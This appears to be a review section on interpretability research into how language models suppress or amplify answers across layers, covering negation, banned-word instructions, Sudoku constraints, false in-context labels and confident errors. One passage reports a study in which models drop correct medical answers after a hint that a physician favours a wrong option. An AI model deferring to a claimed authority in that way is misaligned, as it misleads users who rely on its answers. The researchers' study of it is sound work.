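One experiment tested how the models handle "not" by blocking attention in a few layers at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, blocking attention around layer 14 sharply lowered accuracy, while blocking it around layer 17 raised accuracy. The logit lens was then applied to the attention outputs of layers 10 to 18, and another language model checked the results for words related to "not Y" or to "Y".

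In more than 80 per cent of examples, at least one layer promoted words related to "not Y". For "not gas", for example, the attention output promoted "solid". In more than 30 per cent, at least one layer suppressed words related to Y, such as "Europeans" when Y was "Europe". Both effects were most common at layer 14.

Zhou and colleagues also split the outputs of later MLPs into simpler parts with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild an activation from a few learned directions. For "not open source", one part promoted "Windows" and ".exe". They found such parts in 8 of roughly 20 examples. The tokens these parts lowered were mostly uninterpretable.

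They therefore conclude that models use both methods, with construction playing the larger role. The evidence that construction happens is good, but the evidence that it plays the larger role is weaker. More words usually fit "not in Asia" than "in Asia", which makes construction easier to detect, and the counts don't show how far any logit moved. The word check also covered only the "not" prompts, so we don't know how often the same words would appear after "indeed". Comparing the centred logits of "frog", "dog" and an unrelated word such as "chair" across each pair of prompts would test this more directly.

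### Banned words

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 2,500 prompts with one-word answers, with and without an instruction not to use the expected word. The model broke the ban in 5 per cent of samples when the word's probability without the ban was below 0.2, and in 44 per cent when it was at least 0.8. (These figures come from a corrected version of the single-author preprint, for which Rana reran every experiment.)

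For prompts in the highest range, Rana used DLA to measure how much the last layer contributes to the banned word's logit when the ban is in place.

| Last-layer component | Model obeys (465 prompts) | Model breaks the ban (438 prompts) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | −1.18 | −0.78 | 0.40 |
| MLP | +9.66 | +12.43 | 2.77 |
| Sum | +8.48 | +11.65 | 3.17 |

In this layer, attention suppresses the banned word, but the MLP amplifies it much more strongly. The MLP also accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the difference between the two groups, so failure here has more to do with stronger amplification than with weaker suppression.

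Without the ban, the contributions in the two groups are almost identical. So when the model obeys the ban, the MLP may just be supporting the word less than usual. Rana describes most failures as suppression that never takes effect, which is also consistent with these figures.

There are two reasons for caution. These are raw logits, so the MLP may be raising many other tokens by a similar amount. Rana also sorted the prompts by whether the model's answer contained the word, so the word's logit was bound to be higher in the failures.

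An experiment on 250 prompts gives better evidence of where the ban takes effect. Rana ran each prompt with the ban, but replaced the residual stream at the answer position with its value from the run without the ban. Making this replacement after the last layer reproduces the output without the ban, and it raised the banned word's probability by 0.38 in the prompts where the model had obeyed.

Making the replacement two or three layers earlier raised the probability by at most 0.07. The last two layers could still get information about the ban from the rest of the prompt, and they evidently removed most of the word's probability again. This is good evidence of a late effect, though probabilities alone don't show which logits changed.

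Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, found the strongest effects in the middle layers instead. They disabled attention heads one at a time after a "do not mention" instruction, and classed 29.7 per cent of heads as suppressing the banned word and 26.7 per cent as promoting it. The strongest heads of both kinds were between layers 8 and 17.

The two results needn't conflict. Disabling a head also captures its indirect effects, which DLA leaves out. Mann and colleagues also placed up to 1,024 tokens of other text between the instruction and the point where they measured the word's probability.

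### Digits already on the board

A Sudoku grid allows each digit only once in every row, column and three-by-three box. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on worked solutions, and it solved 97.5 per cent of new puzzles. Each of its 729 main tokens places one digit in one cell, so it is always clear which tokens the model should suppress.

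Many heads in the middle layers read mainly from particular rows, columns or boxes. A head that covers a column lowers the logits for placing a digit in that column if the digit is already there, and raises them if it is absent.

To test this, Kniazev and Fijalkow replaced the outputs of three heads with their averages over 1,280 puzzles. The logits of illegal placements rose by 1.43, 1.69 and 0.94 in the regions that the heads cover. In control regions of the same type that the heads don't specialise in, the logits fell by 0.11 to 0.22. A shift in all the logits would have affected both sets of regions the same way, so this is strong evidence of targeted suppression.

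The last MLP, by contrast, has 91 neurons that each fire when only one legal digit remains for a particular cell. When one fires, it raises the logits of all nine digits for that cell almost equally, by about 3.00 on average. The right digit already ranks above the other eight before this MLP in 98.77 per cent of such cases, so the boost makes the model choose this cell without changing which digit ranks highest.

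On 1,000 boards with two such cells, ablating the neurons for one cell lowered the probability of its correct placement by 0.59. The logit of the correct placement in the other cell rose slightly, by 0.66.

Raw DLA would show these neurons promoting eight wrong answers. If a wrong digit already had the highest logit, they would help the model choose it, but they wouldn't have caused the error. The MLP in Rana's study could be doing something similar for a group of possible answers, and the banned word's raw logit can't show whether it is.

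### The value of a matched prompt

These studies can compare the same token under two conditions, such as "California" when it is forbidden and when "Florida" is forbidden instead, or a digit when it is already in the column and when it isn't. Anything a component always adds to that token's logit cancels out in the comparison, so a constant effect can't be mistaken for suppression. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* makes a similar comparison as a model lists three cities. The first city is the right answer at step one and a repetition at step two, when late attention starts to lower its logit.

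The two prompts should ideally differ only in whether the token ought to be suppressed. In the forbidden-facts study, "California" appears only in the prompt that forbids it, so a head that suppresses any word that appears in the prompt would also appear to obey the instruction. The version with an assistant "from California" mentions the word without forbidding it, and shows that the mention alone can trigger suppression. Rana's prompts without a ban also leave out the expected word. Adding "You may use the word Paris" to them would separate the effect of the ban from that of the mention.

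In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) used another control, an instruction that bans a different concept. Average attention to the original concept's tokens did not differ significantly between the two bans, although some individual heads did respond to the ban on the original concept.

Studies of spontaneous errors often have no matched prompt. When a model miscounts the p's in "apple", no instruction causes the error, so researchers can't remove one to see what the logit of 2 would otherwise have been. The closest substitute is a similar question that the model correctly answers with 2, but sorting prompts by the model's answer makes some difference between them likely, as it does in Rana's comparison.

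## Answers that change between the middle and the last layers

The last layers can suppress a correct answer only if it is already a strong candidate before they run. Some researchers find that the correct answer ranks first in the middle layers but not at the end. Others find the reverse, or no trace of the correct answer.

### False examples in the prompt

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) studied errors that do have a matched prompt. They gave language models classification questions preceded by the same kind of examples, with true labels in some prompts and false labels in others, and used the logit lens to read a prediction from each layer. In the early layers, accuracy was similar for both kinds of prompt. After a critical layer, accuracy fell for the prompts with false labels. They called this overthinking, since the model would have been more accurate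 had it stopped earlier.

They traced part of the decline to false induction heads, late attention heads that attend to earlier examples and copy their labels. Setting five of these heads to zero in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, closed about 38 per cent of the accuracy gap between true and false examples, averaged over 14 datasets. Accuracy with true examples hardly changed. If a model scored 80 per cent with true examples and 50 per cent with false ones, closing 38 per cent of the gap would raise the lower score to about 61 per cent.

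Copying a wrong label from the prompt looks like amplification of a wrong answer. Suppose a film review is positive, but similar reviews in the prompt are labeled "negative". The copying head attends to that label and raises the logit of "negative". Suppression would lower the logit of "positive", which copying doesn't involve. GPT-2's head 10.7 also attends to an earlier token, but it lowers that token's logit.

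Accuracy alone can't confirm this, because it depends only on which label gets the highest probability. The rest of the gap may have other causes, including suppression. It is also debatable whether the model is making a mistake, because a prompt full of false labels sets a pattern, and training on next-token prediction rewards continuing it.

### A wrong lean in the middle layers

*Wrong Before Right* (Deng, 2026) reports the opposite order in 17 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, where the middle layers lean towards the wrong answer and later layers correct it. The study is a single-author preprint, and most of its training results come from one run each.

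The main test set has 278 pairs of prompts. The prompts in a pair differ only in a word or phrase that reverses the answer, such as "not". Suppose one prompt describes a lamp as on and the other as not on, and the possible answers are "bright" and "dark". Let m be the lead of "bright" over "dark", read with the logit lens at layer ℓ. The difference-in-differences measure is

DiD(ℓ) = m_on(ℓ) − m_off(ℓ)

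This equals the right answer's lead in one prompt plus its lead in the other. If "bright" leads by 1 when the lamp is on and by 1.5 when it is off, the result is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, because "bright" is the wrong answer when the lamp is off. The model's general preference for "bright", worth 1.25, cancels out, leaving a shift of 0.25 in the wrong direction from each prompt.

A fixed preference, such as Qwen's for the answer 1 in letter counting, therefore can't produce a negative value. But the measure is a logit difference, so it can't show which of the two logits moved.

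Deng defines the wrong-dip as the largest excursion away from the model's final answer between 25 and 90 per cent of the way through the network. Taking the most extreme point over so many layers exaggerates the effect, since a curve that only fluctuates around zero would also have a dip.

A dip could also come from reading middle layers with an unembedding that doesn't suit them. Deng therefore transplanted the middle-layer hidden state into a run on a neutral prompt and let the remaining layers turn it into an answer. The output favoured the wrong token, so the hidden state does contain that preference in a form later layers can use. However, the size of the dip sometimes differed greatly between the two methods. In Llama-3-8B it was 0.72 with the logit lens and only 0.023 with the transplant.

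In the original run, later layers receive the same state and still produce the right answer. Their attention heads can read the original text, which the neutral prompt lacks. The correction may simply come from those heads bringing in information about "not" that had not yet reached the last position, which would not require any layer to detect or suppress a mistake.

The correction also tends to come earlier than Deng's name for it, "late rescue", suggests. Deng found that the lens reading last disagreed with the output 34 per cent of the way through the network in the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, and 55 to 59 per cent of the way through in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. Removing the contributions of the last 15 per cent of layers from a 7-billion-parameter model lowered accuracy only from 98 to 95 per cent. The removal flipped 11 per cent of answers in the third of pairs with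 the deepest dips and none in the third with the shallowest. Some answers that began with a wrong lean therefore depend on the last layers, but most survive without them.

The dependence was stronger on questions about who did what to whom, where 29.3 per cent of answers flipped in the deep-dip group and 3.4 per cent in the shallow-dip group.

A model doesn't need to lean toward a wrong answer in its middle layers to answer correctly. Deng fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on correct outputs, which brought accuracy on new questions to 100 per cent but increased the transplant dip from 0.129 to 0.360. When Deng added a penalty for wrong leads in the middle layers, accuracy was also 100 per cent, and the dip fell to 0.043. The effect of instruction tuning also varies by model family. It increased the dip by 0.138 in Qwen2.5-7B but reduced it by 0.028 in Llama-3-8B.

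We can't tell from these results how often the opposite happens, where an answer starts right and ends wrong. The models answered at least 97 per cent of the main pairs correctly, so there could be few such cases. The measure also takes the final output as its reference, so it would count a lean towards the right answer before a wrong output as a wrong-dip.

### Confident errors and missing answers

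When a model outputs a wrong answer, the right one may still be present in its internal state but unexpressed. Otherwise it is lost, either because a layer removed it or because the model never worked it out.

Researchers can test whether a model has a correct answer it doesn't give by training a probe to read the correct answer from hidden states, then using the probe on questions the model gets wrong. High accuracy means the answer is still readable, as in the list-counting study, where probes recovered the true count in most cases when the model answered wrongly. Accuracy no better than guessing suggests the answer was lost, though the information may still exist at another token position or in a form the probe can't read.

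Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, argue that the confident factual errors of instruction-tuned models do not conceal correct answers. They tested five base models and their tuned versions on 22,267 questions. Wrong answers with a probability of at least 95 per cent were 10 to 35 times as common in the tuned versions. The exact increase is uncertain, since one of the paper's tables gives a 35-fold rise for Qwen3-8B and another gives a 10-fold rise.

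The paper's linear probes were trained to separate the model's confident right answers from its confident wrong ones. They scored between 0.73 and 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper cites them as evidence that the hidden states don't retain the correct name, but a probe could learn that an answer is probably wrong whether or not the hidden state contains the right one, so the experiment doesn't show whether the name is retained.

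When the models were confidently wrong on TriviaQA, which has many questions about well-known subjects, the first token of the correct answer had a median rank of 5 or 6. On PopQA, which covers more obscure subjects, its median rank was 16 in Qwen and 42 in Mistral. When sampled again with moderate randomness, Mistral repeated the same wrong answer in 68.4 per cent of samples and gave the right one in about 7 per cent. For obscure facts, the model may well have no right answer to suppress.

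Huang and colleagues call the correct token's low ranks suppression, but a low final rank doesn't show that the token ever ranked higher. Tuning doesn't seem to have lowered its rank either, since in Mistral's confident errors the correct token ranked first about 4 per cent of the time in both the base and the tuned model. Following the token's centred logit through the last few layers would show whether it fell.

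The top token's lead over the runner-up grows mostly in the late layers. In Mistral-7B, the lead for confident wrong answers was at most 0.3 over the first 85 per cent of the layers, then passed 4 within three layers. Confident right answers followed almost the same course, so the late layers amplified the leading token whether it was right or wrong. Both groups contained only answers with a final probability above 95 per cent, which guarantees a large final lead but not that it develops so late.

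Further training made models more certain in general. In a Llama-3.1 series with public checkpoints for each training stage, confident errors rose from 0.3 to 3.8 per cent of questions, and confident right answers rose from 6.5 to 24.6 per cent. Multiplying every logit by the same factor, the reverse of flattening, could produce both increases. Something else must have changed some of the answers, because this scaling couldn't change which token ranks first, and the five tuned models were 8 to 11 percentage points less accurate than their base versions.

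### When an expert's hint changes the answer

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, claim to show models losing a right answer. They added a hint to four-option medical exam questions, saying that someone believed a wrong option was correct. On questions the models had answered correctly without a hint, a hint from a board-certified physician cut accuracy to 15 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, 29 per cent in Qwen3-8B and 34 per cent in Gemma-2-9B. The same hint from a first-year medical student had much less effect.

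The researchers trained probes to read the correct letter from runs without a hint, then tested them on runs with one. On the Gemma runs where the physician's hint had changed the answer, probe accuracy fell from above 90 per cent to about 5 per cent. They conclude that the hint erased the correct answer.

If the hidden state contained nothing about the answer, the probe would be right about 25 per cent of the time by chance. It scores 5 per cent, so it chooses a wrong letter nearly every time. Joswin and colleagues explain that it now predicts the hinted letter.

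A simpler explanation is that the probe reads whichever letter the model is about to print. Without a hint, that letter was correct on every question in this comparison. Such a probe would do well without a hint or when the hint left the answer unchanged, and fail when the hint changed it, which is the pattern the study found. So the probes may just reflect the model's choice, and can't show whether the correct answer survives alongside the hinted one.

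The right answer can also remain elsewhere in the prompt. The hint comes after the question and the options, and tokens can't attend to anything that follows them, so the residual streams at the question and the options are identical with and without the hint. Later attention heads can still use whatever the model computed there.

One of the paper's examples suggests that Gemma can still use such information. When asked to reason in writing about a patient with diabetes, it worked out the correct test results despite the hint, but then chose the hinted option, which contradicted those results. A better experiment would train the probe on hinted runs and compare questions where the printed letter is the same but the correct letter differs.

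Joswin and colleagues also used the logit lens to find where the hinted letter overtakes the correct one. This happened at layer 17 in Llama, 28 in Gemma and 29 in Qwen. They plotted probabilities, so a rise in the hinted letter's logit alone would lower the correct letter's probability.

In another test, they measured how the hint changed the residual stream at this layer and added that change to the run without a hint. This moved 63 to 82 per cent of the answers to the hinted letter. Adding the average change over all questions instead moved at most 7 per cent. They take this as evidence that the hint's effect depends on the content of each question. But the hinted letter varied between questions, so pushes towards A, B, C and D would largely cancel when averaged. Averaging separately for each hinted letter would show whether the effect is mainly a push towards that letter.

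### A predicted suppressor that did not appear

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) led to a specific prediction about late suppression. The researchers asked Qwen3-4B whether goals such as cooking dinner or becoming a top chef are short-term or long-term. They then copied the residual stream at the last token from one prompt into another with the opposite answer, one layer at a time. Copying it before layer 20 had almost no effect on the logit difference between "short" and "long". By layer 27, copying it restored about 80 per cent of the difference.

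The right answer's log probability recovered first, and the wrong answer's fell later. The fall was slowest when the wrong answer was "short", reaching 90 per cent of its full size only at layer 35, the last layer, compared with layer 32 for "long". The researchers therefore expected MLPs in layers 28 to 35 to suppress "short" when the right answer was "long", but they did not find this effect when they patched the MLPs' outputs. Even if they had, the MLPs would have been suppressing a wrong answer, which helps the model.

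There may have been no late suppressor, because the softmax can produce the same pattern without one. Suppose "short" and "long" share all the probability, and the copied state moves the right answer's logit lead steadily from −5 to 5. Halfway, the lead is 0 and both words have a probability of 0.5. The right answer's log probability has risen from −5.01 to −0.69, which is 86 per cent of its full rise, while the wrong answer's has fallen from −0.01 to −0.69, only 14 per cent of its full fall. A steady change in the logit difference can therefore look like early promotion of the right answer followed by late suppression of the wrong one.

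A fixed preference for "short" would also explain why "short" falls more slowly. If the preference is worth 1, the right answer's lead runs from −7 to 5 when the right answer is "long" and from −5 to 7 when it is "short". Halfway through, the wrong answer has completed 6 per cent of its fall if it is "short" and 19 per cent if it is "long". The model appears to have such a preference, since it answered "short" in all 15 of its mistakes on clear-cut goals.

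Rios-Sialer and colleagues left those mistakes out of the patching experiment, along with 25 other misclassified pairs. They used only the 160 pairs that the model classified correctly, so the experiment can't show what happens when the model wrongly chooses "short".

### Middle heads that beat the printed answer

The best evidence for unexpressed answers comes from individual attention heads. In *Listening to the Wise Few*, Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024) looked for heads that pick out the correct option in multiple-choice questions. They gave each option a query-key score, which is the dot product of a head's query vector at the last token and its key vector at the line break after that option, without the usual adjustment for position. The option with the highest score counts as the head's answer.

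They chose the best head on 5 per cent of each dataset and tested it on the rest. The table gives accuracy for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. Every column except the last uses prompts without worked examples.

| Dataset | Printed answer | After correction for letter bias | Best head | Printed answer with five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.0% | 62.4% | 63.4% | 63.7% |
| CosmosQA | 80.6% | 84.7% | 84.0% | 86.1% |
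| HellaSwag | 38.8% | 63.0% | 63.4% | 63.6% |
| HaluDialogue | 51.2% | 58.3% | 57.0% | 61.3% |

The useful heads are mostly in the middle layers, 12 to 21 of 32. The model depends on them, since setting them all to zero brought its accuracy close to guessing. Tulchinskii and colleagues write that later layers tend to override the information in these heads, but also that the model hasn't learned to pass that information on to the last layer.

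The correction for letter bias is evidence against an overwrite. It estimates how much the model favours each letter regardless of the question, then removes that preference from the output. Because the adjustment is the same for every question, it can't add information about which option is right. Yet it raises accuracy on HellaSwag by 24 points, almost to the level of the best head. For the additional questions answered correctly, the final logits must still have contained evidence for the right option, but a general preference for other letters outweighed it.

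These errors therefore look more like the model failing to combine the evidence into an answer than like late layers overwriting a correct one. The late layers may still contribute by adding to the letter preference, but that would be a fixed push, like Qwen's minus stamps, rather than suppression of right answers as such. Worked examples in the prompt remove most of the problem.

### Why the results differ

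Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of prompts. Studies that include only questions the model finally gets right exclude cases where a correct answer leads in the middle layers but is later replaced, while studies that include only errors exclude cases where later layers correct a wrong answer.

| Study | Answers followed | Could show right, then wrong | Could show wrong, then right |
|---|---|---|---|
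| Halawi and colleagues | All answers, with true or false examples | Yes | Yes |
| Datta and colleagues (lens) | Wrong answers | Yes | No |
| Deng | Pairs, at least 97 per cent of them correct | Hardly | Yes |
| Huang and colleagues | Confident answers, right and wrong | Yes | Yes |
| Joswin and colleagues (lens) | Answers that a hint made wrong | Yes | No |
| Rios-Sialer and colleagues | Correct answers | No | Yes |

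The tasks also differ in what late attention can take from the prompt. False examples and expert hints put a wrong answer in the prompt, where later heads can copy it. Deng's prompts contain the word that determines the right answer, so the same kind of late attention improves the output. The obscure questions in PopQA contain neither, and the late layers may only raise the probability of a guess.

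"Late" also covers very different depths. The hint takes over about halfway through Llama, at layer 17 of 32, while Mistral's confidence starts to grow after 85 per cent of the layers. Datta and colleagues' claim of suppression concerns the last two layers. A right answer could overtake a wrong one halfway through a network and still lose its lead at the end, so a correction in the middle doesn't contradict suppression near the output.

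The readouts also differ. Only the logit lens shows what the model would predict at the last position, so a probe or a query-key score can indicate a different answer even when no layer has changed the answer.

A fairer comparison would follow every question in one dataset through one model and count how often each layer moves the right answer into first place and how often it moves it out. Balogh made counts of this kind, but only for the last MLP in GPT-2 Small.
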